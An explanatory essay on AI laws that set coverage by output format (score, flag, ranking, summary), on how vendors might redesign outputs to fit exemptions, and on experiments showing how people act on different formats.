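# AI rules based on output format, and systems designed to fit their exemptions

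## How AI rules use the form of an output to decide what is reviewed

Decision-support software gives a person information for a decision about somebody else, such as whether to lend to an applicant, interview a candidate, or call a patient back for tests. Over the past few years, legislators in the United States and the European Union have written laws for such software, and many of these laws define their scope partly by the form of a program's output. For example, a program that gives a candidate a score falls under the law, while one that only summarizes the candidate's file may not. A format-keyed rule uses the form of a system's output to decide whether the system is covered, exempt, or subject to lighter duties.

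Developers can also change the form of an output. A company can replace a number on the screen with a coloured mark, and the people who use the program may go on making the same decisions about the same applicants. A similar problem exists in tax and customs law, where taxpayers and importers have long structured transactions to fit the wording of a rule. AI legislation is newer, and there is little case law on this point.

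### What the software produces

A program that screens people who want to rent a flat might be trained on records of past tenants, including their income, rent, any earlier arrears and whether they fell behind within a year. It learns from these to estimate the probability that a new applicant will fall behind. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, calls this estimate a prediction. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. Nearly everything else the program could show a landlord is derived from this probability.

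If a program that screens rental applicants shows the landlord a number, such as 0.21, or a band, such as "medium risk", its output is a score. A flag is a yes-or-no mark on a case. Developers often make one by comparing a score, which the user may never see, with a threshold. The program flags the applicant when *s* ≥ *t*, where *s* is the score and *t* is the threshold. Suppose four applicants have scores of 0.08, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.64. With *t* = 0.20 the program flags the last two, and with *t* = 0.25 only the last. Either the provider (the party that builds or sells the system) or the deployer (the party that uses it to make decisions) has to choose the threshold. A landlord who sees only the flags at *t* = 0.20 cannot tell the applicant at 0.21, who barely crossed the threshold, from the one at 0.64.

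A classification sorts people into named groups. The simplest kind is a flag, which has two groups, and dividing the score scale at more points creates more groups. A ranking puts applicants in order and may omit their scores. A recommendation proposes an action, such as asking for a guarantor. A summary condenses the file and may contain nothing that looks like a judgement, but the software has still selected what to include.

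The boundaries between these categories are not firm. The European Commission treats a recommendation as a decision once software applies it automatically. A program's "decline" on a rental application is therefore a recommendation if the landlord considers it before deciding, but a decision if the program sends the refusal letter itself. The Commission also acknowledges that generated content can technically be described as a sequence of predictions or decisions. Content is a separate category because generative systems produce so much of it.

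### Review, and the test that comes before it

The duties on covered systems range from notice, which is about the lightest, to premarket clearance, the heaviest. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a landlord who uses a covered system must tell applicants beforehand, and after an unfavourable decision has thirty days to describe in plain language what part the system played. The applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider. An audit demands more, since an outside examiner must test the system. The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), for instance, bars employers from using certain hiring tools without a bias audit from the previous year. Registration puts a system on an official list, often before sale. Premarket clearance requires the provider to show evidence to a regulator and wait for its agreement before selling the product, as makers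 of many medical devices do with the US Food and Drug Administration.

Many of these rules are not yet fully in effect. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the Colorado bill, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces a 2024 act on "high-risk" systems and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. The EU's act came into force in 2024. Legislators amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

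These duties apply only to systems that meet the coverage test, the part of a law that decides which systems it applies to. According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers only software that fits its definition of an AI system, and the vast majority of those systems will have no obligations under it. An audit might reveal that a system treats some group badly, but nobody has to audit a system judged to be outside the law, so mistakes in applying the coverage test tend to go unnoticed. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that the AI Act also requires tools for human oversight, which could reduce people's tendency to over-rely on AI advice, but that providers whose software is outside the act need not supply them.

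Firms also have a financial reason to escape the AI Act's requirements. Yew and colleagues collect estimates that put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 per system, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. Fines run to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, which gives firms a strong reason to stay within the law. Escaping a rule's burden while obeying its letter is called avoidance, as opposed to evasion, which means breaking the rule. Redesigning an output is normally avoidance, so fines do little to discourage it.

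### Where form enters the law

Legislators use the form of an output in three places, and a developer who changes the form gains something different in each.

One method is to list the outputs that trigger coverage. New York City's hiring law applies to tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". An employer whose software produces no such output does not need to commission an audit, however much recruiters rely on the software. The word "including" leaves the list open, as does "such as" in the AI Act's definition, so a new kind of output is not automatically excluded. Colorado's list is broader and ends with any "other information" that helps someone decide about an individual, so the form of the output hardly affects whether the law applies.

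Lists of outputs also become outdated. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions of AI, describe how drafters revisited definitions based on what a system can do after ChatGPT arrived in 2022, to make sure they covered software that generates text and images. The OECD, whose definition many legislatures borrow, revised its own in 2024. Definitions modeled on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill that focused on a system's role in decisions, did not need revising. Some drafters still use older lists. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point to a New York bill that defines AI by its "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" but also regulates the theft of model weights, a concern specific to generative systems.

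A system can also be exempt because of the form of its output. Colorado exempts the use of software to summarize, organize or present information for human review, provided that the software gives no "score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction, or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. US medical device law exempts some software whose recommendations doctors can check themselves. The European Commission similarly interprets "AI system" to exclude a program that only charts a company's sales, partly because the program does not recommend how to improve them. An exemption is more inviting to developers than a trigger list because it describes a product they can set out to build, while a trigger list names things to avoid and may be open-ended.

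Finally, form can decide which duty applies to a system that the law already covers. Colorado lets people correct wrong personal data behind an unfavourable decision, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A rejected tenant can therefore correct a file entry that reads "two missed payments" if there was only one. If the landlord's program has turned that error into a score of 0.64, the tenant can still correct the entry but has no right to a corrected score. The tenant can only ask for reconsideration, which the landlord must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. New York City's enforcement agency similarly sets one bias audit formula for tools that select candidates and another for tools that score them. Under these rules, a provider that changes the form of its output is still covered by the law, but changes its duties or its audit results.

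### Rules, standards and the case for form

A speed limit of 50 miles an hour and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed may aim at the same conduct, but a driver learns what the limit requires before setting out and may learn what "reasonable" required only from a judge. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, based an economic analysis on this difference in timing. A rule has its content before people act, whereas an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answers in advance, but standards tend to cost more each time somebody has to interpret or apply them.

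Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs *A* to write and *a* each time somebody applies it, and a standard costs *B* and *b*, with *A* larger than *B* and *a* smaller than *b*. The rule is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds (*A* − *B*) / (*b* − *a*). If careful drafting costs an extra $500,000 and saves $1,000 in legal advice per system, it recovers its cost after 500 systems. AI laws that cover lending, housing, employment and insurance will pass that number quickly. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a rule when they can cheaply find out what it means for them, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

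Provisions based on output format are closer to bright-line rules than to open-ended standards, because whether a screen shows a number can be determined the day the product ships. The other half of Colorado's exemption, whether an output "materially influences" a decision, is much more of a standard, and statutes mix the two freely. In its guidelines, the European Commission explains each category of output in the AI Act's definition, but it warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out any exhaustive list of what it covers. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

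A rule can be fixed in advance without being crude. Kaplow separates the two properties, and a legislator unhappy with a rule based on output format could write a more detailed one instead of moving to a standard. But short rules do cover some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones that look different. Wang and colleagues give the example of limits on the computing power used to train a model, which can cover climate models but miss misinformation bots that need little computing power.

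The same article, though it argues mainly for regulating uses and consequences, gives a fair account of why legislators like technical criteria. Regulators can verify them easily, apply them consistently and act before a product does any damage. Firms know whether they are covered, and those that aren't have no compliance burden. Wang and colleagues have computing power chiefly in mind, but most of this also applies to the form of an output. An inspector can open the program and see what it displays. To find out how far a landlord relies on it, the inspector would need a record of the landlord's decisions, which doesn't exist before the first sale. The provider is in much the same position, since it controls what its program displays but often doesn't know what customers do with it. If coverage depended wholly on influence, sellers of ordinary office software would face the same question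 about their customers, which is presumably why Colorado's legislators exempted calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls by name.

There is also a reason to regulate by form. A score combines the evidence about a person into one result, so a reader who sees only the score has little left to weigh, while a reader of a fair summary still has to weigh the evidence. If that difference holds in practice, form is a reasonable stand-in for influence and is easy to apply. Even so, Wang and colleagues would keep technical criteria for cases where regulating by use is demonstrably impractical, where the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and where the benefits outweigh the harm. It would be hard for a law on tenant screening to meet those conditions.

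The case for regulating by form assumes that providers won't change an output's form to avoid review. Doing without computing power is expensive, but changing what a screen displays may take an afternoon. Wang and colleagues describe how, when the EU regulated crops produced with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which also alter the plant's genes and may carry comparable or greater risks. The evidence for AI is thinner. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms reshaping systems to escape the AI Act, which they attribute to the law being so new, and they argue largely from precedents in other fields. It is therefore unclear how often providers will do this. When a provider does remove a score, the result depends on how much of the score's influence on decisions remains without the number.

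## When a score, a flag and a sorted list do the same work

Two outputs are functionally equivalent for a given decision process if they lead to the same decision about every person. The decision process covers everything between the output and the decision, including who reads the output, what else the reader knows, how many places there are to fill and how the reader chooses. If a process turns output *x* into a decision *D*(*x*, *i*) about person *i*, then *x* and *y* are equivalent when *D*(*x*, *i*) = *D*(*y*, *i*) for every *i*.

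Two hiring tools that each send 200 people to interview are not equivalent if they send different people, even if both groups contain the same share of women. Equivalence can also depend on the employer, since a flag may replace a score perfectly where there are 200 interview places and poorly where there are 300.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves a general result of this kind. It models a sender who chooses what information a receiver will get, and a receiver who then acts on it. For any signal, however detailed, the sender can find another of equal value to the sender that consists only of a recommended action, which the receiver follows. Suppose a recruiter would interview an applicant after seeing a score of 75, 82 or 93. The sender can merge these scores into one message, "interview". Interviewing was the best response to each score, so it is still the best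 response when the recruiter doesn't know which one the applicant received. The paper compares the probabilities of actions, which is a looser standard than making the same decisions about the same people, but merging scores in this way also preserves each decision. The proof assumes that the receiver reasons correctly, knows how the sender produces the messages and has no information of their own, and real recruiters may not meet any of these conditions.

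### Flags and bands

A flag set by one threshold on a score, like those in the tenant-screening program, divides the scale into two bands. With several thresholds on the same score, an applicant who passes one has also passed every lower one, so applicants differ only in how many flags they have. With *k* thresholds, that number runs from 0 to *k*, which gives *k* + 1 bands.

Three flags therefore reproduce a four-grade scale, and 100 flags, one at each whole number from 1 to 100, reproduce a score from 0 to 100 exactly. A vendor could also use just seven flags as binary digits, since seven digits have 128 combinations and the score has only 101 values. Hardly any recruiter could read the result unaided, though.

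### One score, five products

An employer has 1,000 applicants and 200 interview places. A model gives each applicant a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Thirty applicants score at least 90, ninety at least 80, 210 at least 70, 380 at least 60 and 580 at least 50. Exactly ten score 70, so the top 200 are those who score 71 or more. The recruiter wants to interview the applicants whom the model rates highest and, for now, uses no other information. A vendor could sell this employer any of five products built on the same score.

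If the product shows the score, the recruiter sorts by it and interviews the top 200. If it hides the score and puts a "review first" flag on the top 200, the recruiter interviews everyone with a flag, which is the same 200 people.

A third product shows only a list, sorted by the hidden score. The recruiter works down from the top until the places are full and ends up with the same 200. The vendor can truthfully say that the software hides nobody. But at five minutes a file, reading all 1,000 would take more than 83 hours, and a recruiter who stops after 200 has in effect let the order decide.

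Another product puts up to five flags on each applicant, one each for reaching a score of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The recruiter interviews the 90 people with four or five flags and has 110 places left for the 120 people with exactly three. The recruiter must leave out ten of them, and the flags don't show which ten scored 70. At least 190 of the 200 interviewees will be the same as before, and about 191 if the recruiter chooses the ten at random. The vendor can remove this difference by moving the middle threshold from 70 to 71.

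The last product writes a one-paragraph summary of each applicant. The summary contains no number, label or advice, but the vendor has set the product to write warmly about people who score 71 or more and neutrally about the rest. A recruiter who always notices the difference will choose the same 200 applicants. One who overlooks 20 of the warm summaries and chooses 20 applicants with neutral ones instead will choose 180 of those 200.

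New York City's rules list the forms that the first four products take. In the version that the hiring-software company HiredScore reproduces, the output may be "a score, tag or categorization, recommendation, or ranking". A summary is not on that list, although in this example it serves mostly the same purpose. Whether the law covers an employer also depends on how much the employer relies on the output.

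### How much information the decision uses

Information theory gives a way to check how much of the score the employer needs. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When "yes" has probability *p*, the average information is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

With 200 interviews for 1,000 applicants, *p* is 0.2 and *H* is 0.46 + 0.26, or about 0.72 bits per applicant. A score with 101 possible values can hold up to 6.66 bits, but a yes-or-no flag on the top 200 already carries the full 0.72 bits. The remaining detail in the score has no effect on who gets an interview.

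The relevant measure is how much the output reveals about the decision that the score would have produced, which statisticians call mutual information. The number of bits is not enough, because a flag on 200 people chosen by lottery also carries 0.72 bits but reveals nothing about that decision. A flag on the top 500 carries a full bit, but only 0.24 of it helps to pick out the top 200. The warm and neutral summaries, with 20 mistakes in each direction, keep about 0.49 of the 0.72 bits.

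This suggests two tests for a redesigned product. An examiner can check on paper whether a user could sort, count or filter the new output to find whom the old output would have selected. The examiner can also have the same recruiters use both versions on the same applicants and count the decisions that change. The paper test costs less and needs no customers, but it shows only what a user could do with the output, and people may respond differently to a number than to a coloured mark.

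### Where the equivalence fails

Employers often change the number of interview places after the applications come in, so the table shows how each product performs with 120, 200 and 300 places. Each figure is the average number of interviewees whom a recruiter with the full scores would also have chosen. The figures assume that a recruiter using the product picks at random wherever its output leaves a choice open, and that no other ties fall at a cut-off.

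| Product | 120 places | 200 places | 300 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | 120 | 200 | 300 |
| Flag on the top 200 | 72 | 200 | 213 |
| Unmarked sorted list | 120 | 200 | 300 |
| Five flags | 98 | 191 | 258 |
| Summary with a warm or neutral tone | 65 | 180 | 197 |

The single flag matches the score only at the number of places it was built for. Of the four products that hide the score, the sorted list looks the least like a judgement, but it matches the score for any number of places.

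A vendor can fix the flag by letting the employer type in the number of places, or by adding a slider for the threshold. But a slider lets the employer recover an applicant's score, because the flag disappears once the threshold passes that score. By repeatedly halving the range, the employer can find any score from 0 to 100 in at most seven settings. A coverage test that treats a flag more lightly than a score would need to account for who controls the threshold.

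*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses services where a flag only prompts people to come forward. In its example, 10 in 100 people would request a service unprompted, and a flag raises that chance to 60%. Flagging the top 40 of 100 people produces 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, so it should flag the top 60. If it has only ten places and gives them to requesters at random, low-priority requesters take places from urgent ones, so it should flag the top 30. In a simulation based on a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved.

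A second difficulty is that the vendor may set a different threshold from the one the employer wants. When the number of places isn't fixed, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a calibrated score, where, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out to be positive cases. The best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. If missing a good candidate is four times as bad as a wasted interview, the employer should interview everyone with at least a 20% chance of being good. An employer who considers the two mistakes equally bad should set the threshold at 50%.

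Users of the same model can want very different thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports discussions among clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The discussions produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing more extensive surgery. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. No single flag could suit surgeons at both ends of this range, but a percentage would let each apply their own threshold. According to Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, providers often choose a model without knowing what each of their users is trying to achieve.

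Feng and colleagues build on a comparison that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s, in which one source of information ranks above another if it is at least as useful for every possible decision. A score ranks above any flag derived from it, because anyone with the score can make the flag. Two flags with different thresholds can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some users. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about medical classification, where the relative value of two sources can change with the threshold for treatment. Legislators who think of a flag as a weaker output than a score are therefore right in general, but the flag is just as useful to any user whose threshold is the same as the vendor's.

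A vendor that controls the threshold for a flag can also have more influence than one that shows the score. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, so an investigation that always revealed the truth would produce a 30% conviction rate. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half the people with that result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate rises to 60% even though the judge knows how the investigation works. A hiring vendor paid per interview could likewise flag weaker applicants until the flagged group as a whole was only just worth interviewing. An employer who could see the scores would leave those applicants out.

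In borderline cases, a single flag can't replace a score if the reader has information that the model lacks. Suppose a recruiter interviews anyone who scores at least 71, and anyone recommended by a current employee who scores at least 61. A flag at 71 doesn't separate a recommended applicant with 65 from one with 20. The recruiter needs a second flag at 61, or one label with three values: "interview", "interview if recommended" and "do not interview". Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, call this an action plan, meaning a recommendation for each kind of private information the reader might have. The more kinds there are, the more thresholds the plan may need, and with enough thresholds it is equivalent to the score.

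Murra-Anton and colleagues also give the condition under which a recommendation can replace a richer signal, provided the reader's choice depends only on their beliefs about the case and their private information. The condition is that any plan that is best at two different beliefs must also be best at every belief in between. A recruiter who skims a file when nearly certain either way, and reads closely when unsure, breaks this condition. If the vendor merges "95% suitable" and "5% suitable" into one message, "skim", the recruiter can't tell which score applies and has to read closely after all.

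Sometimes the person a score describes makes the decision. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* argues that a continuous risk is more useful than a risk group when a doctor is counselling a patient or deciding with them. A patient weighing an operation may feel differently about a 12% risk and a 35% risk, even if both are labelled "elevated".

### Layers around the model

A provider can also leave the output as it is and change what surrounds it. Yew and colleagues describe what they call "avoision", conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. They sort the strategies by whether a firm tries to stay outside the act's scope, fit one of its exemptions or land in a category with lighter duties.

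Two of the strategies aimed at scope resemble the hiring example. The act defines an AI system as machine-based and operating with some autonomy. One strategy is to add what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer, a person who receives the software's advice and may ignore it. The firm could then argue that the system has no real autonomy. If the recruiter clicks "confirm" on every "review first" flag, the interview list is the same as if the software had sent the invitations. The argument looks weak, though, because the act's definition lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs, and a recommendation is normally made to a person.

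The other strategy uses the act's exclusion of systems based on rules defined solely by people. Yew and colleagues describe firms wrapping a model in ordinary software and call this "reverse AI-washing", since AI-washing means marketing ordinary software as AI. A model might read each CV and fill in a field called "leadership" with "high" or "low", after which a rule written by an employee invites everyone with "high". A vendor could also score all 1,000 applicants overnight, store the results in a table and sell only the software that looks them up. The visible program contains no AI, but the decisions still come from the model. Alternatively, a person outside the EU reads the model's output and passes on only their own decision to customers in the EU. The act's drafters expected something like this, and the preamble extends the act to output intended for use in the EU.

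The remaining strategies depend less on the form of the output. Some rely on the exemptions for research and open-source software. Others describe the product differently, for instance by presenting a tool for schools as a general-purpose model with education among its many uses. Providers can also describe the intended use very narrowly, so that a customer who goes beyond it takes over the provider's duties.

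Firms responded to laws in this way long before the AI Act. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that a firm avoids a law when it adopts "other forms of conduct with the same effect", which is very nearly functional equivalence. They compare it to designing around a patent, where a competitor builds a product that does the same job without using the protected parts. Their examples come from data law, such as training a model on synthetic records to escape rules about personal information. They argue that escaping such rules gives firms a further reason to like these techniques, but they don't claim that the techniques fail to protect privacy.

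Yew and colleagues found few documented cases under the AI Act. They also concede that courts have yet to interpret the Act and may make some of the strategies implausible, and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions.

### What hiring vendors sell

Several of the five products resemble software already on the market, and the vendors' descriptions suggest how they handle a rule based on output format. Eightfold (2025) shows a match score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, which employers can turn into a ranked list. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) describes a tool from Gem that uses a language model to score each CV from 0 to 100% and shows the results as a ranked list. Both companies' tools have been audited, and Eightfold publishes its information "regardless of whether" the law applies to its model.

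HiredScore grades applicants from A to D, which is equivalent to three flags on one scale. The company believes that its tools fall outside the New York law and stresses that recruiters keep complete discretion, but it commissions bias audits anyway. HiringThing's *How does our applicant tracking system (ATS) use AI?* describes summaries that compare a CV with the job posting and tags that mark who meets the employer's criteria. HiringThing also believes the law doesn't cover its product, because the AI does not rule out or hide anyone. Recruiters can therefore still consider every applicant, but they may not do so when 1,000 files arrive.

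According to FairNow's *Bias Audit for Ashby's Criteria Evaluation Model* (2024), Ashby's hiring software reports whether an applicant "meets", "does not meet" or is "uncertain" on each criterion the employer sets, and it does not combine these marks into a score. A recruiter can create a score by counting the criteria an applicant meets, which sorts applicants into six bands if there are five criteria. But unlike five flags based on one hidden score, each mark covers a different criterion, so a recruiter who cares more about experience than about a degree can give experience more weight. Ashby's marks therefore replace a score only for recruiters who count them.

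None of these pages shows that a vendor changed an output to escape the law, though vendors would be unlikely to admit that on marketing and help pages. The clearest link between the law and a design is in Greenhouse's *The evolving legal landscape of AI in the hiring process*, which two of the company's lawyers wrote in 2023. They explained that Greenhouse did not score, rank or recommend candidates because doing so would jeopardize its commitment to fairness and would also trigger laws like New York's. Employers could instead reject applicants automatically based on one answer, such as "no" to having more than five years' experience. Such a rule involves no model and would reject different people than a score would, so Greenhouse was giving up scoring, not disguising it. Greenhouse has since added a feature that sorts applicants into "Strong", "Good", "Partial" and "Limited" matches, which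 is a score with four bands. An outside firm, Warden AI, regularly audits the feature for bias.

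## Whether people act differently on a score, a flag and a recommendation

The recruiter in the hiring example interviewed whoever the software rated highest, however it displayed the rating. Real recruiters, doctors and judges may be less consistent. If people defer to a recommendation but think for themselves when they see a flag, the two formats are not equivalent in practice, even if anyone could convert one into the other. A rule that treats them differently would then have some basis in behaviour. To test this, researchers need to keep the model's judgement the same and change only how the screen presents it. Few studies do this. Most compare people who have AI help with people who have none, so they measure the effect of a single format and can't show whether another would change people's decisions.

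### The same judgement as a flag and as advice

An experiment by Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, comes close to that design. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. Some worked without AI. The others saw a language model's output, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The flag appeared in exactly the cases where the other wording advised calling the police, so under the instructions both implied the same action.

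The table shows how the model's output changed the odds that a participant called the police. A value of 1 means no effect. Adam and colleagues trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men.

| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
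| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, multiplying the odds by 2.82 raises that to about 55%, and multiplying them by 0.87 lowers it to about 27%. Of the four flag results, only the odds ratio of 1.57 is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

The wording also affected who got a police response. Clinicians who saw the biased recommendations had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police for a Black man as for a white man. For those who saw the biased flags, the odds were 1.12 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. But flags also seem to have made clinicians less likely to follow the unbiased model. The uncertainty ranges for the two effects, 2.74 and 1.57, overlap, so this drop is less certain than the protection flags gave against the biased model.

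Adam and colleagues varied whether the words described the case or told the reader what to do. A "review first" flag in hiring software would probably count as a recommendation in their experiment, because it names an action. New York City's and Colorado's lists of outputs don't make this distinction, and a vendor can switch from one kind of wording to the other by editing a label.

### Adding a recommendation to a score

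Bail decisions in Kentucky offer a test outside the laboratory. Judges there received a risk level for each defendant. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, a score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants that judges not set money bail, the money a defendant must post to leave jail. The recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so it contained no new information about the defendant.

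Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions before and after the change, with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, as the comparison group. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50%. Some of that increase may have come from the policy's instruction to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates judges had been using in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could learn almost nothing new from these defendants' risk level, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

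Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame with whoever designed it if someone the judge releases is rearrested. If this is right, a recommendation can change a decision without changing what the reader believes about the case, and comparing only the information in each output would miss this. The explanation may not apply fully to commercial software, because Kentucky's recommendation came from state policy, and a vendor's label probably gives a landlord or recruiter less protection from blame.

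The effect on who stayed in jail may have been much smaller. An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The brief and Albright measure different outcomes, and some defendants whom judges spared money bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

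The Kentucky evidence is more useful here than the better-known randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In that trial, Imai, Greiner and colleagues gave a judge the results of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. They first analysed it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) describes the results the judge received as two six-level scores, a yes-or-no mark for the risk of violence, and an overall recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. Because the judge saw all of these or none, the trial can't separate the effects of the different formats. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial of the same tool in Utah, which also randomized whether recommendations were available for a case.

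### One answer, several options or only information

A developer who wants to avoid giving a recommendation could offer several options and let the user choose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this kind of display with 228 US critical care physicians. Their model ranked twelve combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs by predicted risk of death. One group of physicians saw the treatment ranked best, a second saw the best two or three as options to consider, and a third saw the worst one to three as options to avoid. All three displays came from the same hidden ranking. The researchers chose complicated cases, in which the model was often wrong. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every treatment beforehand.

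Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions without AI, 56.3% with the single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, and none of the three displays was clearly better or worse than no AI.

A list of options, taken as a whole, influenced physicians' decisions about as much as a single recommendation did. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose that treatment 26.8% of the time, against 8.0% for unaided physicians, a rise of 18.8 points. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, against 15.6% for unaided physicians, a rise of 22.9 points. Each list contained two or three treatments, so the effect on any one of them was weaker. Warnings also influenced physicians, even when they were mistaken.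 When following the warnings would have made decisions worse, physicians chose the treatments they warned against only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

The physicians with a single recommendation did well partly because they adjusted it. When the advice was poor, they often moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as slightly more fluid, which was far more likely to be optimal than a treatment further away. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that one clear answer left physicians more attention for the patient. In comments, several physicians said conflicting options were confusing or frustrating, and 23 who saw the options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead.

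A display of information without any advice is closer to the summaries that Colorado exempts. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers judged 12 simulated injured children under time pressure. They made more correct decisions with an information display plus recommendations than with no AI, but not significantly more with the information display alone. The two displays didn't differ significantly from each other either, so we can't conclude that the recommendations made the difference. With 35 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

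Information alone can change who gets chosen. In a field experiment in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw only résumés, while others also saw a report on each candidate's AI interview. The candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report passed a later blind interview at substantially higher rates. The report added new information as well as a new format, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of format alone.

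Two displays can also produce equally good decisions on average and still pick different people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 British participants, compares AI recommendations with evidence shown without one, using two measures from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of true cases that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false cases accepted, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

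*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity, or *d′*, measures how well someone tells the cases apart, and response bias measures how reluctant they are to say yes. Suppose two recruiters each have 1,000 applicants, 200 of them suitable. The first interviews 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others, and the second interviews 90% and 34.4%. Both have a *d′* of about 1.68, so they are equally good judges, but the first interviews 320 people and the second 455. An examiner who compared only *d′* across formats would miss this difference.

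### Numbers, words and confidence

People don't reliably translate between numbers and words. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but according to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), readers took the phrase to mean around 60%. A landlord who refuses anyone with at least an 80% chance of falling behind on rent would refuse an applicant shown at 92%, but might accept the same applicant if the screen said this was "very likely". *Words or Numbers* (2025) notes that estimates of what such phrases mean vary between people and between studies. Changing a score to a verbal band can therefore make decisions less predictable as well as less precise.

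The way a system displays its confidence has a less consistent effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants agreed with a language model's answer 67.4% of the time when they saw no indication of uncertainty. Agreement rose to 73.0% when uncertainty was marked on each token (a small piece of text). When it was given for the whole answer, agreement was 65.7%, which was not a significant change.

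### Automation bias and selective reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes two errors that follow from it: commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't mark it. Flags seem especially likely to cause omission errors, since most cases carry no flag and a busy reader may take that to mean they are fine. A score appears on every case, so a reader has at least some reason to look at each one.

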